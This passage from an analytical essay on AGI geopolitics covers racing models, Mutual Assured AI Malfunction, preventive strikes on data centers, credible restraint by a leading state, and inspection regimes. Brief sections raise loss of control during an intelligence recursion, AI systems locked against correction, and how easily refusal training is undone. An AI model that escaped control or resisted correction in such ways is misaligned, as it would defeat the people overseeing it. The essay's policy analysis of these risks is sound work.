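If the loss is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each prefers to match the other if the loss is 40, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. The two papers therefore disagree much less than their vocabulary suggests, because they describe the same choice with different estimates of how much a country gains by coming first and risks by hurrying.

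The model assumes that both countries make the same estimates, but in practice one might be more optimistic, and one optimistic government is enough to start a race. Suppose Chinese leaders put the cost at 40 while American leaders put it at 10. China would like to hold back, but if it knows that the United States will accelerate anyway, it does better to accelerate too.

Abraham and colleagues also consider what happens when countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each. A careful country can earn steady returns from ordinary AI while it waits. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if the chance of AGI is 10 percent per round, both countries will stay careful if the careful pace earns each of them at least 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, the careful pace has to earn at least 14 more. Restraint therefore becomes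 harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. The slower developer also seems unlikely to earn more at all unless accidents or public anger hold back the faster one.

A more serious gap for Drexler's question is that the model leaves out preventive attacks. Countries can choose only how fast to go, and they incur the cost *c* only when AGI arrives. A rival making a preventive attack would strike earlier, to stop AGI from arriving.

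### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival's willingness to attack could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state would not try to dominate the others with AI, because it would expect them to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

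Their reasoning begins much like Drexler's. A superintelligence would threaten rivals' survival if its builder kept control of it, and everyone's survival if the builder lost control. Rivals therefore have strong reasons to stop the project in either case. They also have the means, from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the builder could protect itself. It could not currently defend above-ground data centers against the fastest missiles. Putting a large data center underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could still interfere during construction.

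Hendrycks and colleagues object to an American Manhattan Project for the same reason. The commission's program might put top researchers and huge numbers of chips at one desert site visible to satellites. Many of the best researchers would be Chinese citizens. They write that China would not sit idle while the project ran. In their diagram of possible outcomes, the typical result is extreme escalation, and the worst is human extinction.

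The greatest concern in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. The paper gives the example of 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year. A state that started such a process might quickly leave its rivals far behind, or it might lose control of the process.

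Hendrycks and colleagues predict that rivals would sabotage a bid for dominance, and they recommend that states make this threat predictable. One could accept either the prediction or the recommendation alone. Under their proposal, states would tell each other in advance what they would do at each stage, keep data centers away from cities, and allow enough inspection to distinguish a dangerous project from a customer service chatbot. States would also leave their data centers unfortified, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

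The recommendation fits the finding in *Known Unknowns* that a builder will not start if it is certain to be detected and attacked. Drexler's warning would then deter a builder that believed it and expected its rival to detect the project and be able to stop it.

### Can the rival see the project in time?

MAIM's critics doubt that a rival would know when to act. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) worried that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. According to Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that AI development is hard to observe and that a sudden advance could catch states off guard.

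Even a small error rate could be dangerous. Suppose a rival watches 20 large data centers and, at each one, has a 2 percent chance per year of mistaking ordinary work for an intelligence recursion. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given year is 33 percent.

IAPS expects China to track American projects closely, and doubts that American companies could keep Chinese spies from following their technical progress. China would therefore make fewer errors in judging those projects. But if the companies improved their security, as advocates of a national program want, Chinese analysts would have to rely more on guesswork.

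Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these problems come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right that a frightened rival might attack over a false alarm with or without such a theory. But a government that had publicly promised to respond to certain signs would find it harder to ignore them or back down, though MAIM might also reduce mistakes by encouraging inspection.

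### Where the red line would be

Critics complained that MAIM had no clear red lines, the thresholds that a state warns others not to cross. David Abecassis thought that an intelligence recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections the recursion would take months or years.

The time the rival government takes to decide also matters. If research were running ten times as fast as usual, the builder would make 20 weeks of ordinary progress while the rival debated for two weeks.

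Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. An ambiguous line can make a cautious opponent stay well back from it. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

Fully automating AI research is less like shutting down a power grid than it may seem, because shutting down a grid is a deliberate and obvious act of hostility. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, and most plan to automate more of the work. A company could pass from heavy assistance to full automation over several months without anyone deciding to. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest earlier red lines with wider safety margins, but a state would then be threatening to attack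 work that much of the industry considers normal.

### Would the threat stop anyone?

Another objection is that sabotage may be too small a penalty to deter a state from building, since the state would also lose its project by giving it up. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute versions of this argument to Rehman and colleagues and to Abecassis.

The arithmetic supports the critics when success would be worth far more than the program costs. If it would be worth 20 times as much, an attempt is worthwhile whenever the chance of escaping sabotage is above 5 percent. Nuclear deterrence works differently because an attacker whose first strike failed would lose its cities, not just its missiles.

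Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful. A builder that expected sabotage would have to spend money on protection and might choose a slower, safer method of development. If it fortified its sites and refused inspection, its rivals would know it was hostile and could consider "sober next steps". But those steps would presumably be the physical attacks MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary.

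Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that sabotage is less reliable than nuclear retaliation, and that the sabotaged state may not know who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state doesn't need to know, because MAIM relies on rivals stopping the project, not on retaliation. Yet they also want early, mild sabotage to warn a state that it has gone too far. Sabotage can hardly serve as a warning if the state can't trace it or mistakes it for an ordinary fault. The state might also blame a rival for a failure that no one caused.

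Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has been compared to American attacks on Iran's nuclear program. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and a much larger war followed within nine months of the first bombing.

### Escalation

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the real aggression and the threat is self-defense. They expect other governments to accept this view as they come to understand superintelligence. But both sides could sincerely believe they were acting in self-defense, because a country that thought it was racing to protect itself would regard sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

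Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They conclude that states should keep sabotage possible so that a frightened rival has an option short of war.

Other writers prefer to make attacks less useful. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and relies on restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI systems harder to disrupt and to prepare defenses against whatever its adversaries develop. Their goal is for the country to survive the transition with as many choices as possible, whatever course the technology takes, rather than to win the race or slow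 it down.

Whether fortification is wise depends on how frightened the rival is. In the worked example, a rival whose *t* was 30 percent would not start a war, but it might well try sabotage if it could do so easily. Fortified data centers would remove that temptation, and the rival would wait. A rival whose *t* was 60 percent would be willing to fight, so if fortification ruled out sabotage, only war would be left. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to have a desperate rival in mind, while their critics at RAND seem to be thinking of one that is only worried.

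### How likely a preventive attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory of preventive war to AGI. They concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, and RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, kept that conclusion. The risk in their framework depends on four things:

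- what kind of shift in power the state expects
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable anyway, including conflict over the demands a stronger rival would make

Each of these has a counterpart in the earlier example, but the example treated war as the only way to attack. In reality, a state could also try sabotage, which is less dangerous but might only delay a program by months without changing who wins. Destroying the builder's ability to continue would be more effective but could mean nuclear war. An attack becomes attractive only if some option is effective and has consequences the state could accept, which helps explain a low overall estimate of the likelihood of attack.

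A preemptive attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last, according to a passage from the RAND version quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). A leader might "roll the iron dice" and attack if he thought that enemies bent on his country's destruction were about to gain permanent control, and that force could stop them without causing a general war.

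These conditions closely match the advocates' own description of superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash's low estimate should not much reassure someone who shares Aschenbrenner's view of the technology, because the estimate partly reflects doubts that leaders will come to see AGI as he does. According to Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, government advisers probably need to explain to leaders how powerful AI may become if leaders are to manage it, but doing so may also make leaders more willing to attack.

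How long the lead would last is particularly uncertain. A RAND study describes one view in which rivals invest and imitate as they have with earlier technologies, so the leader's advantage fades, and another in which AGI lets the leader entrench itself permanently. A modest difference of opinion about how fast technology spreads could decide whether there is a war. In the worked example, a rival that expected to recover within five periods could still be offered enough to stay at peace, while one that expected to need six would fight.

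Burdette and Demelash also thought that an attack was more likely to be aimed at preserving a monopoly on AGI than at preventing one. That partly reverses Drexler's argument, in which the country that is behind strikes first. A country that already had AGI would know that it worked and might be able to use it to make an attack easier. It would also know that the longer it waited, the more time its rivals would have to catch up. The "leading force" in Drexler's argument would be in the same position.

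Games give some idea of how people might behave under this pressure. In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the AI race, players act as governments and technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that governments in the game that see themselves as falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its system. The designers say this concern has grown over time.

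RAND has run exercises in which participants advise the US government after AGI appears. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI gave a lasting advantage to the first country to develop it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players risk nothing by starting an imaginary war, so the games probably exaggerate how often real leaders would start one. But the result matches Burdette and Demelash's argument that beliefs about the first country's advantage drive the danger.

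### Attacks on data centers

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks disrupted American military systems, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*.

Iran's attacks show that commercial data centers are already military targets and that a state much weaker than the United States can hit them. They reveal much less about whether a state would start a war to stop AGI. Iran was already at war, the data centers mattered to it because of what they were doing at the time, and they were in third countries. A Chinese missile strike on a training site in Texas, by contrast, would start a war between nuclear powers.

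That August, Jacob Stokes, a former White House official who wrote the CNAS report, considered the reverse case: what the United States should do if China were about to reach AGI first, or had already done so. His options included diplomacy, stealing the technology, cyberattacks and, most dangerously, strikes with missiles and bombs. He thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. At a public event he urged American agencies to work out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

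CNAS's formal recommendation was milder than the headlines suggested. The think tank advised the government to hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene, and to set up diplomatic channels with China. The report also doubted that AGI would automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at an acceptable cost. If so, a country that bombed its rival at the moment of the breakthrough could start a war over an advantage that was years away or might never come. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said strikes based on how China might use its data centers would be the height of recklessness.

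Stokes's discussion is good evidence for one part of Drexler's argument. Most estimates put the United States only months ahead of China, and a serious analyst in Washington already thinks the United States should study an attack in case China pulls ahead. Americans who favor a national program should expect analysts in Beijing to be studying an attack on the United States for the same reason.

The reaction in China also shows how quickly a research paper can be seen as a threat. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, compared the idea to terrorism and stressed CNAS's closeness to the American government. It quoted Stokes as wanting to "work backwards from the science to the policy implications" and took this as an admission that he had set out to influence policy, but he had been describing how an earlier generation of officials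 learned about nuclear weapons.

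## Whether a leading state can promise not to abuse its lead

Drexler hoped opponents would see no advantage in attacking if the democracies left every government in control of its own territory. But he also expected the leading force to keep those opponents from catching up.

Drexler suggests a gentle way for the leading force to try to hold a rival back while leaving it in charge at home. The leading force could give other countries "limited assemblers", which would make houses, cars and computers but which their owners could not reprogram. It could also hand out sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, where scientists could experiment safely. Other countries would have less reason to develop their own assemblers. But Drexler calls these delaying tactics, and he thinks that only universal policing on a totalitarian scale could stop independent development indefinitely. To keep the Soviet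 Union behind for good, a leading force would have had to police Soviet laboratories, which it could hardly do without threatening the Soviet government's control of its territory.

Another passage would have worried a Soviet official. Drexler writes that if the leading force stops its opponents from catching up, its shields will not have to withstand attacks "backed by the resources of half a continent", a phrase that in 1986 most obviously described the Soviet Union.

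Drexler was a private citizen, and chapter 11 is partly a forecast of what a leading force would do, so none of this was a statement of American policy. But a rival has to worry about forecasts. A careful Soviet reader could have believed that Drexler meant no harm and still concluded that the United States, once far enough ahead, would have a motive and the means to disarm the Soviet Union.

### Why a sincere promise may not last

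Patell and Guest examine what the United States could do about this fear if it seemed likely to get powerful AI first. They use "trampling" for exploiting a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" for deciding not to do so even when it would be easy. They recommend restraint because it would serve American interests. The United States would give up the option of trampling its rivals, and those rivals would be less likely to start a war that would badly harm the United States even if it won.

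They identify two obstacles, the first of which they call the power shift problem. A government's conduct today, while other states can still hurt it, is weak evidence of how it would behave if they couldn't. Penalties that look large now may also look small later. If AI brought enormous economic growth, a trillion-dollar fine might not worry the country that had to pay it.

The other obstacle is that a state's intentions can change, which is called the type shift problem. In game theory, a state's "type" is what others can't observe about it, in this case how much it would want to exploit a decisive advantage. Most models of signaling hold the type fixed, but an election can replace the people in charge, and those who stay may become more ambitious as they get closer to dominance. No official has ever held that kind of power, so even a long record of moderation is weak evidence of how one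 would use it.

In Patell and Guest's model, a rival that believes the government is restrained today will still attack if the chance of a later change exceeds the harm of war divided by the harm of being trampled. If being trampled would be five times as bad as a war, the rival will tolerate up to a 20 percent chance that the government turns aggressive. At 5 percent a year, that chance reaches 19 percent after four years and 23 percent after five. A promise the rival fully believes today would therefore prevent an attack only if the rival expected the danger to pass within about four years. That may still be enough, because the promise has to last only as long as the builder's advantage does.

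Drexler's proposal for institutions whose objectives would be very hard to change was an early answer to the type shift problem.

### Payments that an aggressive state would also make

A government can try to make a promise believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest group these costs by when the government incurs them and whether it can avoid them by keeping its word.

| | Payment does not depend on later conduct | Payment depends on later conduct |
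|---|---|---|
| Builder pays now | Sunk cost, such as mobilizing troops | Reducible cost, such as a deposit that the builder recovers by keeping its word |
| Builder pays later | Installment cost, such as the upkeep of a foreign base | Tied hands, such as a reputation that the builder loses by breaking its word |

Sunk and installment costs don't make the promise credible, because an aggressive builder would be even more willing to bear them than a restrained one. In the worked example, the treaty gives the rival 30 percent of the prize in every period, and keeping it is worth 7 to the builder. If the breakthrough comes next period and the builder then takes everything, it gets 9.7. Suppose a war today would be worth 4 to the builder, since it would have a 60 percent chance of winning and would lose 2 in the fighting. A builder that meant to keep the treaty would accept costs of up to 3 to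 avoid that war, while one that meant to break it would accept up to 5.7.

The rival can therefore learn nothing from a payment of 2 or 3. A payment of 4 would be no better, because an honest builder would rather fight than make it. The dishonest builder gains more from a few quiet years, so it is always willing to pay more than the honest one. This is a serious problem for the most natural forms of reassurance, such as expensive gestures of goodwill.

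### Penalties and deposits

A penalty that depends on later conduct can instead make even a dishonest builder keep its word. In the example, a builder that breaks the treaty after the breakthrough gains 3 from then on. If it were certain to lose more than 3 by doing so, it would comply, and the rival wouldn't have to know which kind of builder it was dealing with. But it is hard to make the penalty large enough. If the breakthrough also made the prize ten times bigger, the gain from cheating would be 30, and the penalty would have to exceed that.

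Fear of losing its reputation probably isn't enough to make a leading state keep its promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain by it. Other governments usually punish broken promises in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might not need those dealings. Reputation would still matter somewhat, because a government might rather lead a rich world that admires it than tyrannize a resentful one. Patell and Guest don't think a rival should rely on that alone.

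Under an escrow arrangement, the United States would deposit something valuable with a third party and lose it if it broke its promise not to abuse its lead. But if the third party returned the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to break the promise. Patell and Guest's most promising answer is to deposit computer chips. The United States could house a large share of its AI chips in a country it did not control and keep using them remotely, so it would never need them back. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

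A government strong enough to overpower a rival might also be strong enough to recover the chips by force. The host could reduce that risk by destroying them at the first sign of an attack, so that the United States would have to strike both countries at once. A harder problem is that the government might no longer need the chips by then. Once an AI system has designed a new weapon and factories have built it, the government can use the weapon without them. The deposit would deter an attack best if the government needed the computing power throughout, for example to run drones or cyberattacks.

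Patell and Guest also consider penalties that would take effect automatically. A kill switch might cut the power to important military data centers if sensors detected an American first strike. They cite as a precedent the "snapback" rule in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in 2025, but Russia and China denied that the sanctions were back in force. A penalty like this can take effect on paper without a vote, but governments must still be willing to enforce it. A kill switch wouldn't depend on their willingness, but an enemy might trigger it by faking evidence of an attack, so no military would accept one easily.

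### Giving up the ability

The most convincing promise would be one that the builder could not break. Patell and Guest call measures that would make a promise unbreakable "foreclosure guarantees". For example, the builder might remove dangerous abilities from its AI systems, such as the ability to design "wonder weapons", or train the systems to refuse to use those abilities even when the government asked. Drexler's active shields are also in this category.

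A rival would have several reasons to doubt a guarantee of this kind:

- Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone who has a model's files can cheaply undo much of its training.
- The rival would have to check every system it knew about and also rule out hidden ones.
- A system with no dangerous abilities of its own might still help with general research, and the builder could turn the results into weapons.
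- The system might help to build a successor that lacked the guarantee.

The last difficulty seems the most serious. To solve it, each system would have to refuse to help build any successor without the same guarantee. But engineers need to be able to correct an AI system's goals if they discover a mistake, and a guarantee that no one could remove would prevent that. The technique could also lock in bad principles as firmly as good ones. Drexler's institutions carry a milder form of this risk, since they would keep pursuing their objectives even if those turned out to be wrong.

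### What the United States could do now

Patell and Guest also propose a package of measures that would not need a technical breakthrough. They think no single measure would be enough, but several together might be.

The most novel proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how an AI system should behave. The United States has promised to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. Government agencies could also set rules on who may use a version without this restriction, monitor its use, and follow a public procedure for changing the specification. Even a specification that officials could get around would be some evidence of what the government valued.

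A developer who told an AI system to respect China's sovereignty would also have to decide whether the system could help defend Taiwan. In the Shanghai Communiqué, the United States acknowledged the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China but did not endorse it. Patell and Guest worry more generally that a rival might use the offer of commitments to extract concessions well beyond what it needed to survive.

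Other measures concern military appointments and the oversight of secret weapons. The president could appoint military leaders with long records of caring about other states' sovereignty. The Pentagon could change its Special Access Programs, which protect its most sensitive weapons and would probably cover weapons designed with AI. The secretary of defense can now waive normal reporting on such a program and tell only a few members and staff of the relevant congressional committees. Patell and Guest suggest barring these waivers for weapons derived from AI.

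They would also give Congress more say over a first strike. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president who uses force without authorization to report to Congress within 48 hours and, in most cases, to stop within 60 days. Presidents have avoided these requirements by defining their operations narrowly. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that bombing Libya was not "hostilities", and in 2018 the Justice Department concluded that air strikes on Syria were not a war in the constitutional sense. A reform bill introduced in 2014 covered only combat by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, so it would not have covered a brief attack by autonomous weapons.

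Covert action leaves a larger gap in congressional oversight. The president normally has to notify the congressional intelligence committees before a covert operation begins, but in extraordinary circumstances can tell only eight senior members of Congress, or give no advance notice and explain why later. Patell and Guest note that these exceptions could keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely. A builder that disabled its rival through secret cyberattacks might never have to ask for approval.

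A rival might misread some of these reforms. If the Pentagon suddenly wrote special rules for weapons designed by AI, foreign analysts could reasonably suspect that it already had such weapons. Patell and Guest accept that risk because the rules would be fairly weak evidence of a decisive weapon. The gain in trust would probably be small too, so the arguments for and against any one measure are nearly balanced.

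Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. He also wants the United States to show restraint in how it uses each new ability, so that others don't expect it to subjugate them. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to settle the matter. Showing restraint is more useful if AI advances gradually, as he expects, because a government that passes up many small advantages, each more tempting than the last, gives its rival more evidence of its intentions than one that has yet to be tempted. If the decisive advantage arrives all at once, the rival will have no such record to judge by, and even an aggressive government would have behaved well until then.

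### How much trust would be enough

A rival that was certain the breakthrough would come and that the builder was hostile would need complete reassurance, and Patell and Guest doubt that the United States could provide it. A less certain rival would need much less reassurance. In the worked example, the rival fights when *t*, the probability it assigns to the program succeeding and the builder using it against the rival, exceeds about 44 percent.

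Suppose the rival thinks the program has an 80 percent chance of success and that a successful builder would be 70 percent likely to exploit the rival. Then *t* is 56 percent, and no offer will prevent war. If treaties, new laws and a few well-chosen appointments lowered the second estimate only to 50 percent, *t* would still fall to 40 percent and a bargain would become possible.

The table shows the minimum trust at which a peaceful bargain is possible. The last column is for a rival that expects a hostile builder to attack no matter what the rival concedes, so it uses the lower threshold of about 25 percent from the earlier example.

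| Rival's belief that the program will succeed | Chance of being left unharmed that it must see, if it expects to be able to submit | The same, if it expects an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 49% |
| 60% | 26% | 58% |
| 80% | 44% | 68% |
| 100% | 56% | 75% |

A state building the technology can therefore greatly reduce the risk of attack by convincing its rival that the rival would survive submitting. This is close to what Drexler meant by not threatening any government's control of its own territory. The rival's doubts that the technology will work reduce the risk as much as its trust in the builder does, so boasting that a breakthrough is certain makes diplomacy harder.

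Crossing the threshold makes peace possible, but the builder must still make concessions to secure it. At a *t* of 40 percent, it would have to concede 92 percent of the current prize in each period to keep the rival from fighting. Few governments would give up that much, so reassurance that barely crosses the threshold might fail in practice. Further measures would still be worth taking, because each increase in trust would reduce the concession required. If the rival came to believe it had a 75 percent chance of being left unharmed, *t* would fall to 20 percent and the necessary concession to 56 percent.

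### Whether democracies are easier to believe

Drexler's leading force was a group of democracies, and some scholars think democracies can reassure others more easily. In *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that states that want only security can usually convince one another that this is all they want. Modern democracies have an advantage because outsiders can watch their politicians, officials and newspapers argue about foreign policy, so a democracy planning a conquest would have trouble hiding the debate.

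Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, stressed the constraints on democratic leaders as well as their openness. A state that emerges from a major war far stronger than the others can dominate them, withdraw, or build an order that they are willing to join. After 1945 the United States built such an order through institutions such as NATO, which limited its own freedom as well as its partners'. Ikenberry calls this strategic restraint and argues that such institutions "limit the returns to power", so a weaker state can accept a loss without risking everything. He thinks democracies can make these arrangements more durable than other states can.

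Most of the countries that joined that order were allies facing a common enemy or defeated states under occupation, so their experience may be weak evidence of how a rival would react. The end of the Cold War is a more relevant case. Ikenberry argues that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because Western institutions made it less likely that Western countries would exploit Soviet weakness. If he is right, a group of democracies reassured a rival while power was shifting sharply in their favor.

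The Soviet Union kept thousands of nuclear warheads throughout, however, so it would not have been defenseless if its leaders' trust had proved mistaken. They also learned that an informal assurance might not last. In February 1990 the American secretary of state, James Baker, told Gorbachev that NATO's jurisdiction would not move "one inch" to the east. No treaty included the assurance, and in 1999, when the United States had a different president, NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. Historians dispute whether Baker had made a promise that covered those countries, but Russian leaders have often said that a promise was broken.

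### The case against reading intentions

Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argued that neither a state's political system nor its behavior reliably shows what it intends. His Belfer Center summary of the case, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, argues that even in an open democracy, only a handful of people know what the government would do to a major rival, and they can lie if asked. Leaders also have better information than the public and more authority on security, so they can often bring voters around to the policy they prefer.

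Rosato's most damaging point for Drexler is that a government seeking only security may pursue it peacefully but may also decide to eliminate the rivals that threaten it. Kydd's argument depends on recognizing such governments, but Rosato thinks that recognizing one would not be enough to predict what it will do. Drexler's leading force is an example, since it wants protection from dangerous replicators and expects to get it partly by stopping its opponents from catching up.

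Rosato considers future intentions even harder to know than present ones, because new leaders take office and old ones change their minds. In December 2003, for example, Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, agreed to give up his chemical and nuclear weapons programs, and relations with the United States and Britain improved. In 2011, under new leaders, both countries bombed his forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him that October. The Western governments said they were protecting civilians from his army, and they had not planned the uprising. North Korea's foreign ministry nevertheless said in March 2011 that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make the country easier to attack.

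In a later book, Rosato examines several supposed cases of trust between great powers, including the United States and the Soviet Union at the end of the Cold War, and finds that the two sides mistrusted each other and competed for advantage. That doesn't necessarily contradict Ikenberry, because Soviet leaders could have mistrusted the United States and still thought an attack unlikely enough that giving up Eastern Europe was better than fighting for it.

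The same distinction limits what Rosato's argument can prove about preventive war. He shows that a great power can't be confident of another's peaceful intentions, but the rival in the worked example doesn't need confidence to prefer waiting. If it thinks the program has an 80 percent chance of success, it needs only a 44 percent chance of being left unharmed. Uncertainty on that scale would still cause spying, arms races and considerable fear, as Rosato predicts, without making war the better choice. Kydd and three other scholars replied to Rosato in *Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues 2015), and the disagreement remains unsettled. A rival deciding whether to attack has to judge how much the evidence from democratic politics changes its estimate of the chance that it would be left unharmed.

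### The secret parts of democratic government

Democracies are least open about the programs a rival most needs to see. Colaresi (2014) points out in *Not So Exceptional* that democracies routinely let their executives keep national security secrets, and that even Immanuel Kant and Jeremy Bentham, who championed open government, allowed exceptions for national security. An all-out program to build a decisive weapon would almost certainly fall under such an exception. A foreign analyst might follow every public debate in Congress and still learn nothing about a waived Special Access Program.

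Democracies have also used that secrecy against other elected governments. In 1953 the United States and Britain secretly helped to overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, and the following year the CIA organized the removal of Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz. Duck of Minerva's *Debating Covert Intervention and the Democratic Peace* (2015) introduces an exchange over how to reconcile such cases with the idea that democracies don't fight one another. One participant, Michael Poznansky, argues that democracies decide whether to intervene based on whether they expect the other government to remain democratic. If so, their restraint toward one another would not protect a non-democracy such as the Soviet Union in 1986 or China today.

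The parts of democratic politics that a rival can see may alarm it as well. *The Limits of Transparency* (Aftergood, 2006) quotes the scholar Kristin Lord's warning that some disputes rest on real conflicts of interest, which more disclosure would not resolve. A Soviet official who followed American politics in 1950 would have read that the navy secretary had spoken in favor of a war to secure peace and that the administration had disowned the speech. Chinese analysts can now read American proposals to study strikes on China's data centers. They can also see that officials have not adopted those proposals, which offers some reassurance, but they can't see whether a classified version exists.

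## Openness, joint development and defensive systems

A rival that doubts a builder's promises might still trust its own inspectors. If those inspectors could visit every laboratory, the rival would no longer have to guess what a secret program was for. States have rarely allowed that kind of access, and have sometimes refused it even when they had nothing to hide.

### Why states refuse inspectors

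The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Rivals could often save money by cutting their forces together while keeping the same balance of power. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why they seldom do. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but a state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect whatever it wanted.

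Their explanation is that someone who inspects a base for forbidden weapons also learns how to attack it. An agreement needs enough access to catch a violation, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to use what it has learned to attack. Sometimes no amount of access satisfies both conditions.

Their model can be used to work out how a technology's speed affects these conditions. In the illustrative figures below, the builder and the rival again divide a prize worth 10 in total, with a discount factor of 0.9. This rival is stronger than the one in the earlier example. War now would be worth 6.5 to the rival and 1.5 to the builder. A secret program reduces the builder's payoff by 0.1 per period, and success would raise the value of war to the builder from 1.5 to 7.5.

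| Chance per period that a secret program succeeds | Lowest chance per period of catching it that would deter the builder | Most that an attack could be worth to the rival after inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 8.0 |
| 20% | 43% | 7.4 |
| 30% | 78% | 6.8 |

The middle column assumes that inspections don't help the rival fight. When success is unlikely in any one period, even mediocre inspections deter cheating, and the rival can learn a good deal from them without ruining the agreement. When the chance of success is 30 percent, inspectors have to catch nearly four in five violations, and the agreement fails if what they learn raises the value of an attack by more than 0.3. The builder could do well by expelling the inspectors and racing, so the agreement has to give it more, which leaves less to keep the rival from attacking. Inspections therefore need to be more intrusive when a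 technology might arrive suddenly, but they are also harder to accept.

Coe and Vaynman think this trade-off helped cause the Iraq War. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and he lived in some of the palaces that inspectors needed to search. Almost all of Iraq's obstruction took place at sites like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

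The recordings were made during the inspections, so they are better evidence of Saddam's motives than the explanation about Iran he later gave the FBI. Coe and Vaynman also cite research by Gregory Koblentz, who found nothing to corroborate that explanation. American officials took Iraq's resistance as a sign of hidden weapons. A rival could make the same mistake about a builder that kept inspectors out only to protect its other secrets.

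States have reached arms agreements when they could check compliance from outside. In the 1920s the great powers limited their battleships without inspections, because a spy could easily see a battleship under construction. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree to freeze their missile forces, but they limited them in 1972, after satellites made missile silos easy to count.

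The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required inspections because those missiles moved on trucks. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realized it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides settled on much narrower access. At a Soviet missile factory, American inspectors could use a sensor to tell whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type, without learning the technical details of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals had opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

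### Which technologies inspectors can check

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 military technologies and found that the chances of an agreement depend on how easily an outsider can tell a military version from a civilian one and how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology. The second factor matters because inspectors of a widely used technology will come across many unrelated secrets.

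| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian | Long-range missiles: states have several ways to verify limits | Warships and aircraft: states rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
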